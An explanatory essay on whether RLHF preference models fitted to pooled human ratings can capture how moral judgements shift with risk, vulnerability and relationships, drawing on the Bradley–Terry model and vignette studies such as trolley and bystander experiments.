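# Can a preference model trained on pooled ratings capture how human moral judgement depends on context?

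## Preference models, pooled ratings and context effects

A preference model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it to predict human judgements about which sample responses are better, then use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce responses that score highly. Many papers call it a reward model. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, preferred that name because the score is a target for optimisation and need not be an accurate picture of human values.

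The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers developed it for goals that nobody could write down as a rule, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of a longer sequence of training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and train on the results. They can rarely do this for moral questions, so the training signal has to come from people or from other models standing in for them. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

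Moral judgements are particularly difficult for this procedure because they depend on circumstances. Someone who thinks a passer-by ought to break up a fight may think differently if one of the fighters has a knife. Developers commonly merge many people's ratings into one training set, without recording who gave which, and fit a single model to them. It is not obvious whether that model can still capture how the knife changes people's judgements.

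### The bystander example

Suppose a bystander sees someone threatening a stranger in the street. The bystander can step in, call for help or walk away. The risk to the bystander is either low or high, and the stranger is either a child or an able adult, which makes four situations with the same three responses in each. All numbers in this example are invented.

The design imitates a vignette experiment, a survey that gives people short stories and varies chosen facts at random. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a similar grid of stories in which someone witnesses a crime, with four levels each for the crime's severity and the witness's closeness to the culprit. Each version ended by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether "you" report it. Its main subjects were language models, so it is used here as a template for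 the design and not as evidence about people.

Researchers have offered human respondents options much like the bystander's. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, the most likely responses were helping the victim and asking other people for help, and doing nothing was among the least likely. There is good reason to treat stepping in and calling for help separately, because a single question about "helping" can hide differences between them. *The Questionnaire of Intention to Help in VAW Cases (QIHVC)*, an instrument for studying violence against women, measures the two separately. Across five kinds of violence, average scores ranged from 2.42 to 2.92 for confronting the perpetrator, compared with 3.23 to 3.51 for calling the police.

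### Collecting the ratings

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) divides the training process into three steps: collecting preferences, training the reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, which has usually already learned to answer questions by imitating written examples.

In the first step, raters read a prompt and some candidate responses. For example, a user might describe the threat in the street and ask what to do, and the candidates might recommend stepping in, calling for help or walking away. Raters then either give a response a numerical rating, say from 1 to 5, or make a pairwise comparison, which records only which of two responses they prefer. "Pooled ratings" means judgements of either kind, merged across raters.

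Comparisons are more commonly used for training than ratings, partly because they yield more data from the same responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that rating N responses yields N training points, while ranking them yields N(N−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 pairs instead of nine ratings. But a bare comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one option. If most raters slightly favour calling for help and a few think it disastrous, the comparisons show only that a majority favours calling. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes more generally that comparisons can favour one option even though the other has the higher expected reward.

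Some collection schemes also ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, with options such as "A much better" and "A slightly better". According to Lambert, developers most often reduce these answers to a plain winner and loser before training. Meta included a term for preference strength when training Llama 2's reward model, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

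Numerical ratings keep some information about how strong a preference is, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that they are more prone to inconsistency between raters. Ratings and comparisons also can't simply be converted into each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores for responses one at a time, then side by side, and turned both sets into orderings. The orderings disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people attend to different qualities when they can see an alternative.

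*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure. These judgements can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical raters scored similar prompts inconsistently.

### Fitting the preference model

For the second step, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score. They then adjust the model until its scores account for the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

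P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here x is the prompt, including every fact in it about the situation, and a and b are two responses to it. Their scores are r(x,a) and r(x,b). P is the probability that a rater who sees x picks a over b, and the vertical bar means "given". The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

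When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If stepping in scores one point above calling for help, the model predicts that people will choose stepping in 73% of the time. A two-point lead gives 88%, and a one-point deficit gives 27%. The formula above follows from assigning each response a positive strength, making its probability of being chosen equal to its share of the two strengths combined, and defining its score as the logarithm of its strength. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds.

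Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters, judging the same prompt, prefer stepping in over calling for help, a flexible enough model will give stepping in a score about one point higher.

The formula depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to all of them leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether stepping in became worse when the risk rose, only whether it became worse relative to calling for help or walking away.

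The formula also has no symbol for the rater. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) spell out the assumption that all raters share one mechanism of preference. A split of 73 to 27 might come from a hundred people who all waver in the same way, or from 73 people who would always step in and 27 who never would. If each person makes only one comparison, the fitted gap is the same in both cases.

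### Training the policy

In the third step the policy generates responses, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this process tends to find oddities that the preference model happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training maximises

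average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r(x,a)/τ), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For any two responses this gives

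log-odds in the policy = log-odds in the starting model + (r(x,a) − r(x,b))/τ.

Dividing by τ can make the policy much more one-sided than the raters. Suppose the starting model is indifferent between stepping in and calling for help, and 73% of raters prefer stepping in. A preference model that fits their choices perfectly scores stepping in one point higher. When the choice is between those two, the optimal policy recommends stepping in 73% of the time if τ = 1, but 98% of the time if τ = 0.25. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows that a policy may not reflect how divided the raters are, even when the preference model does.

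Some developers skip the separate preference model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the equation above to calculate scores from the language model's probabilities. Because it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, it still gives each response a single score for everyone.

### Context effects and differences between raters

A context effect is the change in a judgement of the same act when one fact about the situation changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measure it for dilemmas with two options, one of which breaks a moral rule. They take the probability of choosing the rule-breaking option after the change and subtract the probability before it. In their survey of 132 people, replacing a stranger in the story with someone close raised that probability by an average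 of 12.2 percentage points.

Raters can differ in their baseline, which is how strongly they favour an act before a fact changes, and in their context slope, which is how far their preference moves, in score units, when the fact changes. Suppose that when the risk is low, Anna favours stepping in over calling for help by two points, and Ben favours calling for help by one point. If a higher risk moves both of them two points towards calling for help, they have different baselines but the same context slope. They still disagree at high risk, because Anna is now indifferent and Ben favours calling for help by three points. Two other raters with the same baseline but different slopes could agree at low risk and disagree at high risk.

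The same slope can produce different changes in probability. Anna's two points lower her chance of choosing to step in from 88% to 50%, a fall of 38 percentage points, while Ben's lower his from 27% to 5%, a fall of 22. Ben's fall is smaller because he already favoured calling for help, so his chance had less room to drop.

How often a model agrees with people on the original scenarios is also a poor guide to whether its judgements shift as theirs do when the context changes. Sauter and Schirmer compared language models with human respondents and found that GPT-4o-Mini matched people on 65% of the unmodified scenarios, while OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched them on only 35%. But when the scenarios included vivid descriptions of suffering, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with the human ones (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o-Mini). The comparison rests on 20 scenarios, so the exact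 figures deserve little weight, but a test that used only the unmodified scenarios would miss how well each model follows the human shifts.

Their survey has a limit common in this kind of work. Each participant saw only one version of a given scenario, so that a first answer couldn't influence a second. The survey therefore shows how the average answer changed between versions, but not how any one person's answer would have changed. To measure Anna's slope for a particular scenario, somebody has to ask her about both versions.

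### What the prompt leaves out

A preference model can respond to the risk of stepping in only if its input contains information about that risk. If the prompt says that the attacker has a knife, the model receives that fact with each response it scores, so training can in principle produce a different score gap between calling for help and stepping in. If the prompt says only that "someone is threatening a stranger", raters have to imagine the rest. One rater might picture a knife and prefer calling for help, while another pictures a loud drunk and prefers stepping in. The dataset then contains opposite preferences for the same prompt but doesn't record why the raters disagreed.

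In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such a reason "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rating but is not an input to the preference model. Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Because family income is not in the data, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

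Their definition of hidden context includes the rater's identity, when developers pool the data anonymously, and the rater's instructions, when the data combines ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. It also includes momentary lapses and noise. They prove that when there is hidden context, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons amounts to applying a voting rule.

The preference model in the bystander example can therefore go wrong in two ways, because it may lack both the risk and the rater's identity. Writing the risk into the prompt fixes only the first problem, since Anna and Ben may still respond to the same written risk by different amounts.

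### Three questions in one

Asking whether a preference model "captures" the way moral judgement depends on context runs together three questions with possibly different answers.

To test whether the model reproduces the average context effect, one can change the risk in the prompt, keep the responses the same, and compare how much the model's predicted choices and a group of raters' choices change. A model might do well on this test even if no individual rater resembles the average.

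A preference model that gives each response a single score cannot represent differences between people's judgements unless something in the prompt indicates who is asking or judging. Whether that is a failure depends on what the developers wanted. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem, and list an average, a subgroup's preferences, an individual's preferences and a robust aggregate as candidates. Developers who fit one model to pooled ratings are choosing among these targets, even if they don't intend to.

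The trained policy may not act on what the preference model has learned. The starting model has leanings of its own, and the strength of the penalty for departing from it determines how far the preference model's scores can override them. Outsiders know least about this stage. Lambert lists whether raters' preferences turn up in the finished models as an open question in the field, and outsiders have few ways to check because companies keep the details secret.

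## How moral judgements change with risk, vulnerability and relationship

### How a vignette experiment isolates one fact

Researchers can test whether a knife changes how people judge a bystander who steps into a fight by writing two stories that differ only in the knife and randomly assigning each participant one to read. Random assignment should put similar numbers of cautious people, parents and former boxers in each group. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the knife is the likely cause. Asking people about fights they have seen wouldn't isolate the knife's effect, because fights with knives may also differ from other fights in where they happen and who takes part.

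In a factorial design, researchers vary several facts at once by writing a version of the situation for every combination. The four situations in the bystander example form such a design. Comparing them shows the average effect of each fact and whether the effect of one fact depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

Changing only one fact in a moral dilemma is difficult. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) reviewed a set of dilemmas that psychologists and neuroscientists had reused for years without validating it, and found unintended differences between the stories. In one, the reader is inspecting a nuclear power plant and must decide whether to push its foreman into an overheating fuel assembly to save a city. The original text mentioned a suspicion that the plant had broken safety rules. Christensen and colleagues deleted this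 detail because it made the foreman look partly to blame, and so easier to sacrifice than the innocent strangers in the other stories.

They also matched the stories' lengths and used the words "kill" and "save" in the same places in each story, because earlier research had found that "kill" inclines people towards doing nothing and "save" towards acting. They edited two stories to remove a promise that nobody would ever find out, because it might have led readers to think about punishment instead of morality.

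The question at the end also affects people's answers. Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which people judged acts more severely when the question used the word "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Answers can also change when the question asks what people would do rather than what is acceptable. Two experiments on the same fact may therefore disagree only because they asked different questions.

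The simplest way to report the size of an effect is the difference between two average ratings. Cohen's d is that difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, so a d of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. Eta squared is the share of all the variation in answers that is associated with the changed fact.

### Risk to other people

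In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save a group of people only by killing or endangering somebody else. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) used such dilemmas to study how numbers and probabilities affect what people think someone should do. In their first experiment, 110 online participants read about a man whose plan would save people from a terrorist attack but kill bystanders. Each participant read one of four versions and gave a rating from −5 (very confident that he should not carry out the plan) to 5 (very confident that he should).

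When the plan would certainly kill one bystander and save two people, the average rating was 0.1, and 48% of participants leaned towards acting. When the bystander had only a 2% chance of dying, with everything else the same, the average was 2.0 and 82% leaned towards acting. The lower risk raised support by 33 percentage points, or about 1.6 points in log-odds, the unit in which the Bradley–Terry model expresses differences between scores. Each group had 27 people, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

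Ryazanov and colleagues explain this kind of shift with a quantity they call the expected ratio:

expected ratio = (number who might be saved × probability of saving them) / (number who might be killed × probability of killing them)

A plan that is certain to kill one person and saves two has a ratio of 2 lives saved per expected death. Cutting the chance of death to 2% raises the ratio to 2/0.02, or 100. A plan that is certain to kill one person and saves a hundred also has a ratio of 100, and participants rated it about as highly as the 2% plan, at 2.2. Killing 99 people to save 100 gives a ratio barely above 1. Participants gave that plan an average rating of −2.2, even though it leaves one more person alive than doing nothing.

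People may instead care about the net number of lives saved. To test this, the researchers kept the ratio at 2 and compared killing 1 to save 2, killing 10 to save 20, and killing 100 to save 200. Among 135 participants, the averages ranged only from −0.2 to 0.3. A second test, with 129 participants and a more detailed story, also found no clear difference. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a small effect.

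In the detailed story, a missile is heading for a house. Bob can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. Ryazanov and colleagues used this story in two larger experiments that varied probability while holding the expected ratio fixed. Their third study, with 616 participants, varied the chance that the explosion would kill the people in the field. As that chance fell, they put more people in the field, so that a certain death for one person became a 1% chance of death for a hundred. In their fourth study, with 603 participants, the deaths in the field were certain. They varied the chance that the missile would otherwise kill the people in its path, adding people as the chance fell. The averages below combine three expected ratios, from 1.25 to 5.

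| Probability | Average rating when it was the chance of killing people in the field | Average rating when it was the chance that the missile would otherwise kill people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 |

The middle column shows no trend. The number of potential victims rose each time the risk fell, so this does not show that people ignore the risk of harm. Participants seem to have treated a small risk to many people as equivalent to a certain death for a few. Their average ratings did rise with the ratio, from 1.4 at a ratio of 1.25 to 3.0 at a ratio of 5.

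In the rescue cases, by contrast, participants were much less willing to endorse a certain killing when the people it protected might have been safe anyway (right-hand column). The share leaning towards acting rose from 40% when the missile had a 1% chance of killing those people to 84% when it was certain to. Probability accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings here, compared with about 1% for the ratio. In the street example, the nearest equivalent is how sure the bystander is that the attacker will hurt the stranger. The word "risk" in a prompt could refer to this or to the danger to the bystander.

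The missile story also shows that a second fact can easily change along with the one under study. Participants endorsed acting far more in this story than in the terrorism story, even with the same numbers of lives (d = 0.78), and Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that concrete detail caused the difference. But in the terrorism story the plan works only if the bystander dies, while in the missile story the people in the field die as a side effect. Christensen and colleagues found that people were more willing to cause a death as a side effect than to use it as a means, so detail may not fully explain the difference.

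Ryazanov and colleagues think their results fit threshold deontology, the theory that killing is normally forbidden but that the prohibition no longer applies when the good at stake is large enough compared with the harm. They suggest that people set this threshold at different ratios of good to harm. Each participant rated only one version, so the data can't show anyone's threshold directly. Average support would rise smoothly whether each person switched abruptly at a different ratio or everyone gradually became more confident. The researchers accept that their results do not establish how people reason.

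### Disagreement about risky rescues

Averages also hide disagreement about whether it is right to gamble. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people in the United States to imagine captaining a ship in a storm, with 50 people awaiting rescue on an island. One option has a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The other is certain to save 45, chosen by lottery. Both save 45 people on average. Participants could answer that morality requires the gamble, that it requires the sure rescue, or that it permits either.

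All three answers had considerable support, but the fewest people said that choosing the sure rescue was required. The same was true of a case about dispersing or concentrating toxic gas among 50 people. When the choice affected only one person's remaining years of life, answers were fairly evenly split in a case about an antidote, while in a case about gas more people said that either option was permissible.

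Yeo gave other participants versions in which the gamble had only a 10% chance of success and the sure rescue saved five people. The pattern of answers did not differ detectably between the two probabilities in any of the four cases. However, the study could have missed a moderate shift, because about half of the 800 people recruited failed an attention check, leaving between 92 and 103 usable answers per case and only around 50 for each probability. Nobody answered at both probabilities, so the study also could not show whether the change pushed some people towards the gamble and others away from it, leaving the totals unchanged.

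Ryazanov's group asks people how confident they are that someone "should" act. Yeo also objects to this question, because people who think an act is merely permitted and people who think it is compulsory might both give a high rating. Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem, because they force raters who find both options acceptable to choose one.

### Risk to the person acting

The bystander in the street worries about getting hurt. Christensen and colleagues tested how judgements change when the protagonist's own life is at stake. They asked 43 students, all native Spanish speakers, to read 46 dilemmas in which killing someone would save more people. The students imagined themselves as the protagonist and answered on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it").

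On average, participants were slightly more willing to kill when doing so would also save their own life (4.51) than when it would save only others (4.28). The statistical evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.043), and the average combines two opposite patterns. When the plan used the victim's death as a means of saving the others, having one's own life at stake raised the rating from 3.87 to 4.60. When the death was a side effect, it lowered the rating from 4.68 to 4.42. The statistical evidence for this interaction was much stronger than for the average difference. Self-interest may therefore have a sizeable effect whose direction depends on how the victim dies, even though its average effect is small.

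Besides the small sample, the design of the dilemmas is a reason for caution here. Each dilemma has two versions, one in which the protagonist causes the harm directly and one in which the protagonist sets off a process that causes it, so these can be compared within the same story. But whether the protagonist's life is at stake seems to vary between stories, so comparing dilemmas on that factor also partly means comparing, say, a burning building with a stricken submarine. A new set of stories might give a different result.

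These dilemmas also differ from the street example in that self-interest favours acting, because the protagonist will die otherwise. A bystander in the street is safe if they do nothing, so self-interest favours staying back. The phrase "your life is in danger" therefore doesn't indicate by itself which choice the danger favours, and a preference model has to infer that from the rest of the story.

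Experiments on real and staged emergencies come closer to what people face in public. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. It found an overall bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present, of −0.35 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when helpers risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues argue that people recognise dangerous emergencies more quickly and that other bystanders can provide physical support.

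The finding is about how much other people's presence affects helping, and doesn't show that danger makes people more likely to help overall. It comes mainly from comparing emergencies that also differed in other ways, and it concerns whether people help rather than whether they think they ought to. Still, it suggests that "other people are nearby" and "the attacker has a knife" should not be treated as two facts with separate, fixed effects.

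### Vulnerability

People generally object more to harming someone who is easy to hurt. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues cite earlier research in which people condemned harm to children and people with developmental disabilities more harshly than harm to typical adults. They study what they call assumptions of vulnerability, which are beliefs about how susceptible someone or something is to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. They measure these beliefs with three questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In a pilot study, 139 Americans rated an orphan girl 4.13 on average, a professional wrestler 2.42 and the head of a large company 1.85.

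Womick and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect moral judgement by giving 506 Americans a story about a homeless man who asks a wealthy chief executive for money. The executive is walking to her car after working late, when it is almost dark, and she hurries past him. One group read the story and then rated how wrong her behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7. Before giving their ratings, a second group wrote a few sentences about how the executive might be vulnerable, and a third group did the same for the homeless man.

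Writing about the executive's vulnerability lowered the average from 4.34 to 3.85, about a third of a standard deviation. Writing about the homeless man's vulnerability left it almost unchanged, at 4.38. The comparison with the group that wrote nothing supports the view that people judge a possible wrongdoer more leniently after thinking about her vulnerability. It doesn't support Womick and colleagues' conclusion that making people see someone as more vulnerable makes them judge wrongs against that person more harshly.

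Participants already regarded homeless people as highly vulnerable, which may have left the writing task little room to raise their ratings of that vulnerability. Those ratings were not detectably higher than in the group that wrote nothing, so the experiment gives little information about what would happen if the victim really became more vulnerable. The effect on judgements of the executive may reflect risk to her as much as her vulnerability. A woman alone near a garage at dusk might reasonably fear stopping for a stranger, and participants who wrote about her vulnerability may have had that fear in mind.

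A more direct method is to change who the victim is. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues, 2018) did this with an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Players chose between two outcomes whose victims differed in features such as number, age, sex and social status. The game collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences included sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones.

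The preference for the young is relevant to a bystander who sees someone threatening a child, but it does not cleanly measure vulnerability. A child is easier to hurt than an adult and also has more years of life to lose. Very old people can be frail, yet the visitors tended to sacrifice them, so youth seems to have mattered in these choices for reasons beyond physical fragility. A better study of vulnerability in the street example would compare adults of the same age, one of whom has an injury or disability that makes escape difficult.

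### Relationship

In *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, Bleske-Rechek, Nelson, Baker and colleagues (2010) used a dilemma in which diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills one person on another track. They varied who that one person was, and participants were less likely to divert the trolley if that person was young, a genetic relative or a romantic partner. Christensen and colleagues likewise cite evidence that closeness to the victim can influence moral judgement more than the number of people saved does, though they caution that the question needs further research.

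The effect of closeness on moral judgement varies from case to case, so a model cannot learn one effect and apply it everywhere. In the trolley case, closeness makes people less willing to act, because acting would kill the person they love. In the survey by Sauter and Schirmer, people were more willing to break a moral rule when the stories involved someone close to them. If the stranger in the street were the bystander's sister, closeness would presumably favour stepping in. If the attacker were the bystander's brother, it might favour talking to him over calling the police. A preference model therefore needs information about who is close to whom and how each response would affect them.

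### Risk and vulnerability together

In the bystander example, risk could matter less when the victim is a child. Suppose higher risk moves the average rating two points from stepping in towards calling for help when the victim is an able adult, but only one point when the victim is a child. The interaction is the difference between those changes, 2 − 1 = 1 point. An experiment with only adult victims would measure the two-point change but not the smaller change for children.

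None of the experiments above answers this question. Ryazanov and colleagues varied the probability of death but not the victims' vulnerability, and Womick and colleagues drew attention to vulnerability without varying danger. The Moral Machine varied its characters' ages, but their fates were known with certainty.

Testing whether the effect of risk depends on a second factor takes many participants. If each of the four versions has the same number of readers and answers vary equally within each, the margin of error for the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects of risk, is twice as large as for the average effect of risk. Measuring the interaction with the same precision therefore takes four times as many participants.

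The available evidence gives little reason to assume that these effects add up. Christensen and colleagues varied whether the protagonist causes the harm directly, whether the protagonist's life is at stake, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the death is a means or a side effect. Five of the six possible pairs of these facts showed a statistically significant interaction. For instance, making the death a means rather than a side effect reduced willingness by about half a point when the protagonist caused the harm directly, but by only a tenth of a point when the harm was indirect.

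### Shared effects and effects that differ between people

Pooling ratings is less likely to erase an effect that moves nearly everyone in the same direction than one that moves different groups in opposite directions. Few of these experiments can distinguish the two because most, like Sauter and Schirmer's survey, showed each person only one version of a story. Christensen and colleagues had every student judge every kind of dilemma, so their data could in principle show how individuals differ, but they mainly analysed group averages.

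Womick and colleagues provide the best evidence on the distinction, because they measured people's politics as well as their judgements. They asked 381 Americans how vulnerable each of twenty targets was, and how immoral it would be to hurt it. People who rated a target as more vulnerable also thought it more immoral to hurt it, and this link was about equally strong among liberals and conservatives. But the two groups differed in whom they saw as vulnerable. Liberals gave higher vulnerability ratings to animals and convicted criminals, among others, while conservatives gave higher ratings to fetuses, God and corporations.

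Larger surveys found similar divisions. Among 932 Americans, more conservative participants saw undocumented immigrants, Muslims and transgender people as less vulnerable (a correlation of −0.47) and authorities, state troopers and corporate leaders as more vulnerable (0.29). A survey of 1,832 religious Americans found the same pattern, though the correlation for the powerful groups was weaker. Even strong conservatives rated the marginalised groups as more vulnerable than the powerful ones, but they saw a much smaller gap than liberals did. Answers were stable when 758 participants repeated the questions a week later (a reliability of 0.88), so the disagreement isn't just due to careless answering.

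Liberals' and conservatives' responses therefore look similar when the change is measured by how vulnerable the victim seems to each rater, but they can differ a great deal when it is measured by what the story says. Suppose a prompt replaces an off-duty state trooper with an undocumented immigrant as the person under threat. A liberal rater may see a large increase in vulnerability and a conservative rater a small one, so the same edit produces different context slopes. The preference model receives the words "state trooper" or "undocumented immigrant", but not how vulnerable each rater thinks that person is.

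These political findings are correlations, and politics may also affect moral judgement in ways other than through beliefs about vulnerability. In another survey, of 400 Americans judging six contentious issues, conservatism still predicted moral judgements after Womick and colleagues controlled for assumed vulnerability. All of their participants lived in the United States, so the same divisions may not appear elsewhere.

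In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues grouped countries by the similarity of their inhabitants' choices and found three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster containing many Asian countries than in the other two, and strongest in one made up largely of Latin American countries. All three clusters shared this preference, so pooled answers would still favour the young, but how strongly would depend on how many raters came from each part of the world. The participants were volunteers who had found the game online, and mostly young, educated men, so even a dataset of this size doesn't represent each country's population.

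## Judging an act right and being willing to do it

Participants in the experiments on risk, vulnerability and closeness answered different questions. Ryazanov's participants said what a man in a story should do, Womick's rated how wrong a woman's behaviour was, and Christensen's students said whether they themselves would kill. One person's answers to these questions can differ. For example, someone may think it admirable to step into a street fight but expect not to do it themselves. Anyone testing whether a preference model has learned the effect of a knife must therefore specify which of these answers the model should predict.

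### Acceptability and willingness

Researchers often use two trolley dilemmas to compare whether people judge an act right with whether they are willing to do it. In the switch dilemma, diverting the trolley kills one person but saves five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which participants chose to act more often than they judged acting acceptable. In one, they chose to act 51% of the time but judged it acceptable only 43% of the time. In another, 85% said they would act and 65% thought it permissible. In the third, 52.5% said they would act, although 65.7% thought it wrong. These last two figures total 118.2%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18% said they would do something they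 considered wrong.

The 2025 study compared 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. Each read two versions of both dilemmas, one in which the people hit by the train would die and one in which they would be severely injured but with no lasting consequences. For each version, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable, then rated how likely they would be to do it themselves, from 0 to 100%. This time willingness was lower than acceptability in both groups. The type of question accounted for about 5% of the variation in the English answers and 12% in the Chinese ones. Whether the victims would die or only be injured made no detectable difference.

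The reversal is most likely due to the wording. The earlier studies asked participants what they found acceptable, while this one asked them to predict other people's opinions. The researchers suggest that people see themselves as more principled than others, and so expect others to accept sacrifices that they themselves would reject. Participants in this study also always answered the acceptability question first, which could have influenced their second answer, but one of the earlier studies used the same order and found the opposite gap.

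The choice of question also affected how different the two cultures looked. English participants rated themselves more likely to act than Chinese participants did (d = 0.28), but the groups' estimates of acceptability did not differ detectably (d = 0.10). The evidence that the cultural difference depends on the question was modest (p = 0.042), and the Chinese sample was younger and included more women. Still, a developer who collected only acceptability estimates might conclude that the two groups agreed.

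*The Perspective-Simulating Mind*, a 2026 preprint, provides a more direct comparison. Its 156 participants each read one of the two dilemmas and were asked, in random order, whether the action was morally acceptable and whether they would do it.

| Dilemma | Participants | Found it acceptable | Would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 74 | 78% | 85% |
| Footbridge | 82 | 20% | 4% |

More people were willing to divert the trolley than thought it acceptable, but fewer were willing to push than thought pushing acceptable. According to the preprint's supplementary analyses, three people said they would push, while the percentages imply that 16 found pushing acceptable.

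In these figures, the size of the context effect also depends on which question people answer. Moving from the switch to the footbridge lowers the log-odds of judging the act acceptable by about 2.7 and the log-odds of being willing to do it by about 5.0. A preference model fitted to the willingness answers would therefore learn a much larger effect than one fitted to the acceptability answers. The willingness estimate is imprecise because so few people said they would push, but even if six had said yes instead of three, the fall would have been about 4.3. The two dilemmas differ in several ways, including physical contact and whether the death is a means or a side effect, so we can't tell from these figures which difference matters.

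### Acts that are good but not required

Personal danger gives people a reason not to do something, even if they still judge it right. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good but goes beyond what morality requires. Running into a burning house to rescue a stranger is a standard example. Most people would admire a neighbour who did this, but few would blame one who waited for the fire brigade.

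"It is right to step in" can mean that stepping in is a good thing to do, or that failing to do so would be wrong. Suppose the attacker in the street is unarmed and much weaker than the bystander. Many people would say the bystander has a duty to step in. If the attacker has a knife, the bystander may no longer have that duty, because stepping in would be too much to require. Stepping in could still be just as good, or even more admirable because it takes more courage. But the bystander has more to lose and is probably less willing to do it.

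This reasoning applies only to danger to the bystander. If stepping in might provoke the attacker into stabbing the victim, it becomes a worse choice as well as a more frightening one, and people do judge an act partly by the risks it imposes on others. The same knife can create both dangers, so when raters support stepping in less, they may think it has become wrong, optional or merely harder to do.

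Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but did not want to own one, which would put their own lives at risk. These views are consistent, because people can think a sacrifice would be good without thinking that they must volunteer for it. But a preference model trained on answers to "which car is more moral?" would give a higher score to a different car than one trained on answers to "which car would you buy?".

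The students who answered Christensen's dilemmas said what they would do, so their answers don't show whether they also thought that self-preservation made killing more acceptable.

Yeo's objection to "should" ratings applies here too, because a scale from "bad" to "good" can't show that an act is good but not required. Raters who score responses by how admirable they seem may reward heroism, as raters appear to have done in a driving experiment discussed later.

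### What people say and what they do

People answering "would you do it?" are predicting their own behaviour, and they can be poor at that. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. For each shock, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken it, or the full £1 to cancel it. A random multiplier would then raise whatever they had left to as much as £200. The participants believed they were watching the shocks live, but the video was prerecorded and the other volunteer was working with the researchers.

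All 20 participants kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. Only 7% said they would keep anything, and the average amount was £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted that participants would keep less when the money and shocks were real.

Part of this gap may come from the format. The short description asked people to choose between spending the £20 to stop every shock and keeping all of it, while the real task let them keep a little of the money on each of 20 shocks. The reported average and spread for the description are consistent with two people keeping everything and 24 keeping nothing.

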